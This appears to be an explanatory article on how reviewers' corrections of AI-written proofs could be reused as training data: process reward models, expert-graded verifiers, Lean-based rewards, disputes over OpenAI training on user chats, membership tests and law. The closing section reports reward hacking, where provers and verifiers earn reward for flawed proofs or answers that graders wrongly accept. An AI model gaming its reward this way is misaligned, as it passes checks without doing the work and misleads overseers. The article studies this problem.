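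Step 3 is false, because 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24. The theorem is true, so nobody would find the mistake by testing it on examples. A reviewer might point out the counterexample 12 and repair the proof as follows. Two of the four numbers are even, and one of those two is a multiple of 4, so P is divisible by 8. P is also divisible by 3, and 3 and 8 have no common factor greater than 1, so P is divisible by 24.

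### Three routes from reviewer to model

Paid annotation is the best documented route. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI had human labellers mark individual steps of model-written solutions. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had mathematical experts score whole proofs. Mercor's 2026 advertisements for people to grade model-written proofs suggest that companies still buy such judgements.

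Paid reviewers submit their work in the format the company specified. Each record in the dataset OpenAI released in 2023 contains one solution, a code for the person who labelled it, ratings for its steps and the time the person took. The record for the invented proof would show good ratings for steps 1 and 2 and a bad one for step 3. Step 4 would have no rating, because for most of the project labellers stopped at the first error.

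Conversations produce messier records. Suppose a mathematician asks a chatbot for a proof of the theorem, gets the faulty one, objects that 12 is a counterexample, and accepts the chatbot's second attempt. A company could take both proofs from the log, store them as a worse and a better answer to the same question, and train a model to prefer the better one.

A reviewer's correction could become training data, but the public evidence doesn't show that this has happened. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's in-house models worked with "expert feedback" from mathematicians during a week-long sprint for the First Proof test in February 2026. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI concluded after expert feedback that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct and that one it had been confident about was wrong. Neither report mentions training models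 on this feedback.

Every company can read the public record, including the reviewer's critics and the original company's competitors. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI announced its October withdrawals, and the reason for them, in the public repository that held the manuscripts. Such repositories normally keep earlier versions, so anyone can compare a faulty passage with its correction. Discussions are also public. In July 2025, members of the Lean community's chat discussed OpenAI's solutions to that year's International Mathematical Olympiad in a thread that is archived on the open web (Jiang 2025, *openai claiming gold medal results*). Within an hour and a half of the first message, they had posted a link to the proofs and reported that three former medallists had scored them 35 out of 42.

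Companies have documented some training on material like this. Lightman and colleagues report that the text OpenAI used to prepare its models included about 880 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of free-form mathematical discussion, but they don't name the websites. DeepSeek took 17,503 problems from the contest collections of Art of Problem Solving, an online community for competition mathematics. Neither paper describes training on outsiders' corrections to a company's own research proofs, though this would be technically possible.

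Formal libraries are a more established source of training data. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) note in *LeanPRM* that researchers have widely used Lean and Mathlib to build training data for models that write formal proofs. A volunteer who corrects a definition in Mathlib therefore improves the material that later models learn from, even if no one intended the correction as training data.

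### What each method would store

The same correction looks quite different in each kind of training set.

| Training method | Record for the invented proof | What a person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The repaired proof, or a web page with the faulty proof and the objection, as plain text | Text |
| Fine-tuning on repaired proofs | The theorem as the question and the repaired proof as the answer | The repair |
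| Step labels | The faulty proof, with steps 1 and 2 marked right and step 3 marked wrong | The place of the first error |
| Verifier trained on expert grades | The faulty proof with a score of 0, and perhaps the repaired proof with a score of 1 | A score |
| Reward from a proof assistant | The theorem and the attempted proof in Lean, with the result "rejected" | A faithful formal statement |

If a company adds only the repaired proof to its pretraining text, the model isn't trained on the mistake. A forum page with the mistake, the counterexample and the repair contains more information, but pretraining on it trains the model to predict all of it, including the false step. The correction, at perhaps 100 tokens, would also make up only one part in 15 million of the 1.5 billion tokens in OpenAI's 2023 mathematical mixture, which was itself a small supplement to general pretraining.

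That mixture also had about 500 million tokens that Lightman and colleagues call "critiques grading data". They don't explain the term in their list. It probably refers to text that judges other text, which would mean OpenAI was already training on written criticism in 2023. We can't tell from the label alone who wrote that criticism.

*Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, 2024) argues that models need more of this material. The paper, whose co-authors include the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and András Juhász, proposes recording how mathematicians work as well as what they prove. It points out that textbooks and articles leave out most of the intermediate conjectures, searches for counterexamples and analogies that lead to a proof, and that most test sets record whether an answer is wrong but not how it went wrong. A reviewer's exchange about step 3 would supply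 both the missing reasoning and a description of the error. Because the paper is about what future datasets should contain, it is evidence that such exchanges are valuable, but not that any company uses them.

Fine-tuning on repaired proofs resembles teaching a student from worked solutions. The company shows the model the theorem and adjusts the model so that it is more likely to reply with the repaired proof. In the documented cases where companies fine-tuned on selected solutions, the models had written the solutions themselves. OpenAI used solutions that had reached the right final answer, but only to teach its model to write in separate steps.

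OpenAI collected some human repairs in the first phase of its 2023 project, when labellers could write their own next step if every step the model suggested was wrong. This phase produced only about 5% of the labels, and its solutions often stalled in reasonable steps that made little progress. In the second phase, OpenAI generated whole solutions in advance and asked labellers only to find the first error. Writing a repair takes a reviewer longer than marking an error, and the marks were enough for OpenAI's purpose.

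### Step labels

A model that learns from step labels is usually called a process reward model. After reading each step, it estimates the probability that the step is right. Training reduces the following loss:

L(θ) = −[log p_θ(c₁ | x, y₁) + log p_θ(c₂ | x, y₁, y₂) + … + log p_θ(c_k | x, y₁, …, y_k)]

Here x is the problem, y_t is the text of step t, c_t is the reviewer's label for that step, k is the number of the last labelled step, and θ is the set of all adjustable numbers in the model. The probability that the model assigns to the reviewer's label, given the problem and steps 1 to t, is p_θ(c_t | x, y₁, …, y_t), and log is the natural logarithm. The loss counts predictions only at the end of each step, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

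Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "right" for step 1, 0.8 to "right" for step 2 and 0.3 to "wrong" for step 3. The loss is about 1.53, with 1.20 of it from step 3. If training raises the probability of "wrong" at step 3 to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.43. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the usual objective in another form, as maximizing the probability of the first error's true position. Here that probability starts at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216, and its negative logarithm is again 1.53.

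Lightman and colleagues scored each whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are right. If the model gives step 4 a probability of 0.9, the invented proof scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.45, before training on the correction. After training, it scores about 0.06. A company can use these scores to pick the best of many attempts, or as a reward when it trains a model to write proofs.

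This took a lot of labour in the 2023 project. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. They then produced more than a million labels, about 800,000 of them usable, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. OpenAI used the resulting model to choose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem and solved 78.2% of 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% using a model trained only on final answers.

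Those problems are easy for current models, but how OpenAI chose which solutions to label still matters for reviewers. It mostly gave its labellers "convincing" wrong solutions, which its best process reward model rated highly even though they ended in a wrong answer. Using a simulation in which a large model stood in for the human labellers, the researchers estimated that this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution. If something similar holds for research proofs, an error in a manuscript that OpenAI had already checked and published would be unusually useful for training.

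### Verifier models trained on expert grades

A research proof rarely has a final answer that a program can check, so companies have turned to verifier models. DeepSeek's November 2025 work is the most fully described example from a company. Its experts scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic was sound but it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal error. The invented proof would get 0, because the rest of it depends on the false step.

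DeepSeek then trained the verifier to write an analysis of each proof and to predict the expert's score. The first version of the reward was

f × (1 − |v − e|)

where e is the expert's score, v is the verifier's score, and f is 1 if the analysis follows the required format and 0 otherwise. For the invented proof, a verifier that gives 0 earns the full reward, one that gives 0.5 earns half, and one that gives 1 earns nothing.

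A verifier could still earn the full reward if it gave the invented proof 0 because of a mistaken objection to step 1. DeepSeek therefore asked experts to score the analyses as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those scores. It then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, which removes the benefit of inventing an objection. By the meta-verifier's scores, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted proof scores stayed the same.

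The finished verifier supplies the reward for the prover, the model that writes proofs. DeepSeek also has the prover evaluate its own proof, and rewards the two parts together:

R = f × [0.76 × v + 0.24 × (1 − |u − v|) × m]

R is the prover's reward, v is the verifier's score for the proof, u is the score the prover gives its own proof, m is the quality of that self-evaluation, and f is again the format check. If the prover writes the invented proof and gives itself 1, then v = 0 and the reward is 0. If it writes the same proof but identifies the false step and gives itself 0, the reward is 0.24. If it writes the repaired proof and evaluates it accurately, the reward is 1.

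The expert's score e does not appear in the second formula. It affects the prover only through the verifier, which can grade any number of further proofs using only computing power. An expert's score for one proof of a divisibility theorem may therefore influence the rewards for thousands of proofs on other subjects, but none of those rewards can be traced back to it.

Shao and colleagues don't say how many expert judgements they used. They describe scores for a random sample of proofs on the 17,503 problems, scores for the verifier's analyses, and later rounds in which people reviewed problems the verifier had flagged. The total could be a few hundred or many thousands.

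The researchers report that people did no labelling in the last two rounds. Instead, the verifier analysed each proof several times, and further model calls checked whether the problems it found were real. For the invented proof, several analyses would probably give 0 and cite the counterexample 12, and if the check confirmed enough of them, the system would store a label of 0. A proof got 1 if no analysis found a real problem. The researchers found that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. The resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, so the method can produce a strong prover, at least for contest problems.

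### How the 2026 studies replaced human labels

Researchers have since tried to use fewer expert judgements from the start. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 20,904 records, each with a problem, a proof and a verdict. Three AI models judged each proof five times in total, and the team kept it only if all five verdicts agreed. People then checked samples from each of 30 groups of proofs, where the proofs in a group shared a problem source, a model and a prompting method. The team rejected 12 groups. In the other 18, people agreed with the models 94.3% of the time on average, so about 6% of the labels may be wrong.

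The audit took less than 100 hours, while the team estimated that people would have needed at least 1,200 hours to label everything. 1,200 hours works out to about three and a half minutes per proof, which is realistic for competition problems. At 40 hours each, labelling 20,904 research proofs would take more than 800,000 hours. No company is likely to pay for that many, so automatic labels and free public corrections are more attractive for research mathematics.

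Other projects have replaced people in checking the labels too. To choose a grader for training a small prover, *QED-Nano* (2026) compared candidates on 60 of its training problems and treated the grades of another model, Gemini 3 Pro, as correct. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes step verifiers that learn without any known correct labels. One version writes a reason before each verdict, so its record for step 3 would contain the counterexample as well as the word "incorrect".

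The Stanford system that searches for errors and then checks them one at a time uses the training data closest to an ordinary reviewer's comment. Nie and colleagues trained its validator on records that each contain a problem, a proof, one alleged error and a label for whether that error invalidates the proof. Models assigned the labels using reference solutions. An objection to step 3 of the invented proof would be a positive example if at least three of five model judgements confirmed it. Any objection to a correct proof would be a negative example. Even a reviewer's errors could therefore be useful once somebody had corrected them. For instance, the mistaken complaint about a missing bar in OpenAI's quantum parallel repetition paper would fit well as a negative example.

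| Work | What each label covers | Source of the labels | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | One step | Human labellers | About 800,000 |
| Shao and colleagues | A proof, or an analysis of one | Experts, then models in the last two rounds | No total given |
| Yang and colleagues | A proof | Three AI models | At least 900, to audit samples |
| Nie and colleagues | One alleged error | AI models with reference solutions | None reported for the labels |
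| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | One step | Lean and AI models | None |

The figure of 900 is a minimum, since Yang and colleagues checked at least 30 proofs in each of the 30 groups. Only the first two projects in the table come from a company's own published account of its training. The others show what is feasible, and OpenAI and Anthropic may train their current models in a similar way or quite differently.

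Human grades remain the standard for testing AI verifiers. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had experts grade proposed solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and used the grades to evaluate AI verifiers. They write that checking such proofs still relies mainly on expert inspection. So even if a company needed fewer expert judgements for training, it could still want some for testing.

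### Rewards from a proof assistant

A prover can learn from a proof assistant's feedback without any human verdict. The model writes a proof in Lean and receives 1 if the kernel accepts it and 0 if it does not. The formal version of the invented proof would fail at step 3, since Lean cannot prove a false statement, and the prover would get 0. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues list DeepSeek-Prover, Kimina-Prover and Seed-Prover among the provers that learn from this kind of feedback.

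Their own project uses Lean to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary language. A Claude model writes each step in both prose and Lean, without feedback on whether the Lean version works. Lean then finds the first step that fails, and a second model call classifies the fault as either mathematical or only in the Lean code. If the fault is mathematical, that step and all later ones are labeled "incorrect". The labels for the invented proof would be correct, correct, incorrect, incorrect. The project produced 152,005 labels on 10,634 proofs this way.

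The verifier that learns from these labels never reads the Lean version. Its reward on a faulty proof is

r = 0.7 × a × b + 0.3 × d

where a is the share of the correct steps that it marks correct, b is the share of the incorrect steps that it marks incorrect, and d is 1 if its overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. A verifier that marks only step 3 of the invented proof as wrong gets 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Most mathematicians would consider that answer perfect, but this labelling rule treats step 4 as wrong too because it depends on step 3.

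The labels are less reliable than their source suggests. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 re-examine 60 steps labeled with the two most common types of mathematical error, and it judged 26 of them correct and justified. The researchers think that in most of these cases the mathematics was right and the Lean code had failed for a technical reason. A human reviewer would rarely mark a correct step wrong for that reason, so careful human labels may still be worth having.

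Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same small model separately on automatic labels from Lean and on OpenAI's human labels from 2023, using the same number of updates. The automatic labels gave better results on four of five tests. On olympiad proofs that people had graded, balanced accuracy, which weights correct and faulty proofs equally, was 66.4% with the automatic labels and 57.0% with the human labels. The human labels gave better results on the test with short solutions like those OpenAI had labelled. Because the two sets also contain different kinds of proof, the comparison doesn't show that Lean labels proofs better than people do. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 85.4% on the olympiad proofs with instructions alone, so a leading company would probably gain less from either set.

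Lean also checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement expresses the intended theorem. If someone formalizing the theorem types 12 instead of 24, Steps 1 and 2 are enough for a valid proof, since a number divisible by 4 and 3 is divisible by 12. The prover then receives the full reward for proving the wrong theorem. A statement auditor who notices the mistake provides information that the reward doesn't.

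The same applies to credit, which the published grading rules handle badly. DeepSeek instructs its verifier to withhold a full score from a solution that relies on a result from another paper without proving it. This rule suits contests, but research papers routinely cite established theorems without proving them. A company that wanted its prover to use and credit the literature properly would need different grades, and the specialists who now check its manuscripts for missing citations are best placed to supply them.

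## Whether anyone can tell that checking work was used in training

A mathematician who wants to charge a company for training on a correction, or to forbid the training, has to find out whether it happened. The company can search its own records, but outsiders usually have only the finished model, and sometimes they don't have access to that either. In 2026 several mathematicians asked whether OpenAI had trained on their conversations with its products. They were worried about original research, but a correction typed into the same products would leave the same kind of record.

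### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked for most of a year with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic employee who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They studied whether a smoothly moving fluid can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. They used several AI models, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 7 September 2026 they announced that a blowup can occur in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction), when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

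OpenAI had told Buckmaster the day before that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the corresponding question for fluids with viscosity. He responded with a public statement. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that he questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a research direction it learned about from the pair's work, and whether private Codex material had contributed. By his account, he asked OpenAI's researchers whether the model had trained on the pair's sessions or had access to them, and they told him that it did not look up user data. When he asked again about training, he got no answer. He did not claim to know what had happened, and *your data never left your computer* (2026), a personal blog post, quotes him as saying, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

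OpenAI published its proof on 8 September. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its AI agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release or accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that its models had benefited from "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products".

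The denial and the admission can both be true, because a model that trained on a user's file earlier could use what it learned without opening the file while working on a problem. Training on user data was also part of OpenAI's normal business. According to *your data never left your computer*, the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, confirmed that it uses feedback and de-identified data from users to improve ChatGPT and Codex.

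The dates fit either answer. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. They then set the model to work on all the open ones. The agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. Buckmaster dates the pair's main result to 15 August. For training on that result to have helped, OpenAI would have had to collect, de-identify and select the sessions within three weeks. That seems fast, but the pair's earlier drafts had been in Codex for longer.

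Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X about Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof, "Now that we can see their work, the approaches appear to be different," according to Axios. OpenAI pointed out that its agents had also produced a blowup for the Euler equations, but without an outside force, while the pair's result uses one. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair had solved the forced version first.

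On the Navier–Stokes problem, though, OpenAI's proof does use an outside force. Buckmaster took this as a warning sign, because he knew of almost nobody else pursuing that route. The overlap has a public explanation. Scientific American credits the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on their work. The European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper cites them and their colleague Fan Zheng. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI had assigned separate groups of them to every official version of the problem, including those with a force, so they could have found this route without the drafts from Buckmaster's team.

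Comparing the proofs can't settle whether the model trained on the pair's sessions. Two proofs can be similar because both teams read the same papers. They can also differ even if the model did train on the sessions, because a record of failed attempts might help it avoid dead ends without any recognizable passage from the sessions appearing in its proof.

OpenAI also benefited from the rumour, and no rule about training data would have prevented that, because the rumour contained no user data. Believing that a problem has just become solvable is a good reason to spend money on it, and OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving this one in the "millions of dollars".

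### Thom's question about his conversations

Andreas Thom, a group theorist at the Technical University of Dresden, had asked OpenAI about training a month earlier. One of the ten results OpenAI announced in August was the first example of a non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite permutations cannot approximate well. The proof depended on methods that Thom had developed with Gábor Kun. His guest essay on Terence Tao's blog, *On the existence of non-sofic groups* (Thom, 2026), describes what happened when he wrote to two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck.

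Part of his email was about credit. OpenAI had said in its announcement that there had been "no progress" on the problem in the previous decade, although the proof relied on a 2019 paper. Sellke largely agreed with the complaint, and OpenAI changed the announcement. This complaint was easy to resolve because anyone could compare the announcement with the 2019 paper.

Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing extensions of Thom's work with Kun in their ChatGPT conversations. Thom also asked whether those conversations had been in the training data or accessible to the model while it reasoned. Sellke's whole answer was, "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

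After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes statement, Thom could no longer tell whether Sellke had denied both possibilities or only direct access. He now considers the answer materially misleading, whatever Sellke intended. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reported on 10 September that OpenAI had not publicly addressed Thom's posts about it. Sellke's sentence could be true, but Thom objects that OpenAI gave no basis for it and that the company's later, more cautious wording about other users makes a flat denial harder to accept.

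Thom acknowledges that his methods were public, so OpenAI's use of them doesn't prove that the model trained on his chats. He asked whether it had because most experts had favoured other approaches. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone starts with a 5% estimate of the chance that OpenAI trained on his chats. If a model trained on them would choose his route 40% of the time, and a model not trained on them would choose it 20% of the time, seeing the route doubles the odds from 1:19 to 2:19. This raises the chance to about 10%, which is far too low to justify billing OpenAI, though high enough to justify asking the question.

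Thom wants OpenAI to disclose the relevant privacy settings, datasets and checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training), and to explain what it means by de-identified data derived from usage. The term could cover anything from a count of how many people ask about group theory to a complete conversation without the user's name. Such a conversation could still contain a whole proof because, as Thom writes, de-identification "does not remove the intellectual content of a mathematical idea".

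A draft on a public website can raise similar doubts. theHigherGeometer quotes a mathematician who understood that his unfinished paper, which someone had put online without his knowledge in January 2025, had become "a feed of the AI models". In July 2026 a student sent him a 37-page AI-generated document comparing the draft with a seven-page AI paper. The comparison suggests that a model could read the draft when someone asked about it, but it doesn't show that the model behind the seven-page paper had trained on the draft.

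### What companies do with conversations by default

Whether a company trains on a conversation can depend on the user's account and settings. By default, OpenAI trains on chats from Free, Plus and Pro accounts, but not on those from its business and education services, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users opted in. It now does so unless they opt out, as Wheeler (2025) explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. AINews' *Anthropic privacy update Claude users face 5 year data retention choice* (2025) reports that this change did not affect Anthropic's services for companies, governments, education and software developers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* ties training to a setting called Keep Activity, which users have to turn off if they object.

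| Company | Personal accounts | Business accounts | Academic accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | No training by default | No training by default |
| Anthropic (Wheeler, AINews) | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | Consumer policy does not apply | Consumer policy does not apply to Claude for Education |
| Google | Trains on chats while Keep Activity is on | No training outside the customer's organization without permission | Same as business accounts |

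An academic account here means one that a university or a special programme provides, so a professor who pays for ChatGPT Plus has a personal account. The difference is easy to miss in the free programme for researchers that OpenAI launched in July with 10,000 places. OpenAI promises no training by default in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. According to its *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the programme has given new participants Plus seats since November in a dedicated workspace, which they have to select. If they check a proof in their personal workspace by mistake, the consumer default presumably applies. OpenAI may also study how participants use ChatGPT, and may combine their data with public data to do so.

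Opting out at OpenAI covers only new conversations, so when Thom switched off training on 29 June, the change didn't apply to his earlier chats. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. A reviewer who gives a faulty proof a thumbs down could therefore let OpenAI train on the whole discussion of the error. The ChatGPT setting also doesn't change Codex's separate control for training on a user's full working environment, according to the same page.

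Anthropic's training setting applies to new or resumed chats and coding sessions, according to *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), so reopening an old chat brings it under the current setting. If the user allows training, Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years. When someone who has turned off Google's Keep Activity setting submits feedback, it can include the previous 24 hours of chats, which Google may keep for up to three years. Google also warns that the settings do not control whether it turns chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

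That last exception resembles the possibility OpenAI could not rule out. ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' terms, quotes a clause in OpenAI's privacy policy that allows it to use de-identified data "for any purpose" and to share it. According to another of the website's records, data that OpenAI has already separated from an account may persist after the user deletes the account. De-identification protects users' privacy, but it also removes part of the record of where the data came from, so OpenAI may be unable to find one user's contribution by searching for the account.

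These settings don't cover corrections that reviewers post on public websites. Google trains its language models mainly on publicly available web pages and lets publishers restrict some uses of their sites. The website's owner makes that choice, so a commenter can't make it separately.

### What a membership test can show

Suppose the reviewer who found the false step in the invented divisibility proof suspects that a company trained on her comment. She can try a membership test, which estimates whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A common version measures how well the model predicts the text:

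S(x) = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the comment, x₁ to xₙ are its tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A low score means the model predicts the comment well. Training on a text usually lowers its score, so an unusually low score is a reason to suspect that the model was trained on the comment.

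Good mathematics is often easy to predict. Her comment gave the counterexample 12, which is the smallest positive one, so any capable model would probably find it without having seen her comment. She also needs to compare her comment with texts that the company did not use, on the same subject, in a similar style and from the same period. If those texts are newer than her comment, the test may detect changes in vocabulary or topic instead of training.

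A test's errors matter more when companies train on only a few of the corrections. Suppose a company trained on 100 of 1,000 corrections, and a test detects 30% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 30 corrections that the company used and 45 that it did not, so only 40% of accusations based on the test would be right. The test would also miss 70 corrections that the company used, leaving the reviewers who wrote them without evidence.

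A reviewer can run a better test if she prepares it before posting her comment. She generates 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random to include in her public comment, and keeps the other 999 private. Once the company releases a new model, she measures the score of every string. If the company did not train on her comment, the published string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the lowest score. With this method, she doesn't need to find fair comparison texts. But a company's filters may delete meaningless strings, a string that appears only once may affect the model too little to detect, and the method can't help with comments she has already posted.

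If a model without internet access reproduces a page of a mathematician's unusual prose word for word, it almost certainly trained on that page or a copy of it. Failure to reproduce the page is very weak evidence that the model didn't train on it, since models don't memorize most of what they train on.

All these tests require access to the model, and measuring scores also requires the probabilities it assigns to each token, which many commercial products don't provide. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the model was internal, so outsiders could not have tested it. The tests also depend on wording. If a company reduces a review to a score of 0, or has another model paraphrase it, the wording disappears but the useful information remains.

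A positive result would still not show that the comment helped. Only the company could measure that, by training the model again without the comment, and the effect would probably be too small to distinguish from the random variation between training runs.

The company can run a better test than any outsider. With Thom's permission, OpenAI could search its training datasets for passages from his conversations, even after removing account names. A match would show that the passages were in the data, while finding none in complete records would rule out word-for-word copies but not paraphrases or scores. An independent auditor could do the search without publishing the datasets. Google already has outside auditors check its handling of business customers' data against international standards, but auditing general procedures is much less specific than tracing one conversation.

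If reviewers had to prove reuse to collect a fee, companies would seldom have to pay it. A fee for the review itself avoids this problem because both sides know that the review took place. A ban on reuse is harder to enforce, and a company that obeys one may also struggle to prove that it did unless it has kept good records.

### What the law and the Leiden Declaration ask for

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property excludes "mathematical concepts as such" from that protection. A reviewer may therefore own the wording of a two-page explanation of why a proof fails, but not the reason it fails. Anyone may use the number 12 as a counterexample, and a note that a sign should be negative may be too short to be protected. A company may need permission or a legal exception to copy the explanation into a dataset,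 but copyright generally does not require either for using only the mathematical point. A contract between the reviewer and the company could impose further limits.

Disclosure law does little to help reviewers find out whether their work was used in training. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers the main datasets, the most heavily scraped websites and whether the company used data from users' interactions, but it does not require a list of individual documents. A reviewer might learn that a company had scraped a forum, but not whether her comment remained after filtering. A company may not have to publish a summary for a model it uses only internally.

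Mathematicians have asked for stronger protection. A 16-member group convened by the mathematician Jim Portegies after a conference in the Netherlands wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration calls on professional societies to draft sample licences, says companies should not train on material without its author's consent, and asks for publishing agreements that let authors opt out. An opt-out rule is weaker than a consent requirement because it lets a company train on the work of everyone who says nothing. Neither would cover a comment on a website unless the site adopted similar terms, and the declaration proposes no way to check that companies comply.

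The declaration's request on attribution is easier to enforce. It asks mathematicians who use AI to search for the sources that made a result possible and to credit them, because models often fail to cite the work they draw on. If authors cannot establish proper attribution, they should say so in the paper. Readers can check the credits against the published literature without knowing what a model trained on, as Thom did when he objected to the phrase "no progress". They can't check whether an idea came from a private chat if it exists only there.

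## What reused checking does to later models and to tests of them

Outsiders can rarely tell what data a commercial model was trained on, but researchers who train their own models know the data and can measure its effect. Their experiments show that training on expert-graded proofs makes models better at judging proofs. But models can learn the experts' mistakes, and a model trained on experts' verdicts is no longer an independent check on their work. A published solution or correction can also make a problem unreliable as a test.

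### What graded proofs add

The clearest measurement is in *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Its 13 judges had all competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. In four weeks they graded 5,062 AI-written proofs of 1,010 competition problems, marking each correct or incorrect with a short reason. The researchers then trained a small open model on some of these verdicts, rewarding it when it agreed with the judge, and tested it on 292 other proofs.

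Before training, the model agreed with the human verdict on 70.7% of the test proofs. Rejecting every proof would have scored 64%, because 36% of them were correct. After training, the model scored 83.8%, judging about 38 more proofs correctly than before. Taking a majority vote of five attempts raised its score to 88.1%. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro got the same score by majority vote.

The test proofs came from the same mix of contests and models as the training proofs, which probably inflates the trained model's score. Dekoninck and colleagues found that it did worse on other material, though still better than the untrained version. About 84% of the problems were at high-school level, so the experiment is good evidence about contest proofs but only suggestive about research proofs.

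Nie and colleagues later used the same corpus, with other collections of graded proofs, to train the validator in their error-checking system. When the system had to accept every correct proof, training raised the share of wrong Putnam proofs it rejected from 0% to 85.8%. On research problems from First Proof, the share rose only from 50.4% to 57.8%, which is less than the untrained result varied between trials. Most of the training problems came from contests, so corrections to research proofs might help more with research than thousands more contest grades would.

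The benefit for models that write proofs is harder to isolate. DeepSeek's prover, trained with the help of expert scores, beat the best human on a Putnam exam by 28 points. But Shao and colleagues changed several things at once, and their results don't show how much of the prover's performance came from the expert scores.

Other developers then used the DeepSeek model's proofs as training data. *QED-Nano* used 7,500 of them to prepare a model less than a hundredth of the DeepSeek model's size, which later scored 40% on a set of olympiad-style problems, or 57% with much more computing per problem. The scores from DeepSeek's experts therefore helped shape a model whose developers had never dealt with those experts.

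### Mistakes that later models learn

If a reviewer overlooks the false step in the invented divisibility proof and gives the proof full marks, training on that score rewards a verifier for accepting that a number divisible by 4 and 6 must be divisible by 24. One such score among thousands would do little harm, but if experts often overlook the same kind of step, the verifier could learn to overlook it too.

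Careful graders make mistakes. Two judges graded about 10% of the Open Proof Corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If their mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, which would mean roughly 250 wrong verdicts in the corpus. Dekoninck and colleagues attribute most disagreements to errors that one judge had overlooked, so judges probably passed flawed proofs more often than they failed good ones. The *QED-Nano* team deliberately kept incorrect proofs in its training set because they might still teach the model something about writing proofs.

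A verifier's random mistakes are fairly harmless when it supplies the rewards for training a prover. If it accepts 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones, correct proofs still earn far more reward. Consistent mistakes are worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of a prover's proofs are correct, 20% contain a false step that the verifier always accepts, and the verifier rejects the other 70%. If training eliminates the rejected kind and leaves the other two in the same proportion, the share of its proofs that are rewarded rises from 30% to 100%, but the share that are correct rises from 10% to only 33%.

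*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets up a similar situation with a language model. The model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the verifier checks only the last pair. An answer with five wrong pairs and a correct last one gets the same reward as a fully correct answer. Similarly, a proof verifier that checked only the conclusion would accept the invented proof, since the theorem is true.

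The best measurements of this effect come from medicine and science. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on rewards from an AI verifier, while a panel of stronger judges scored the same answers. With a weak verifier, the reward climbed steeply, but the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger verifier reduced the gap, but the panel still rejected 15% to 21% of the points for which medical answers had begun to earn credit, and 19% to 28% of those in science answers.

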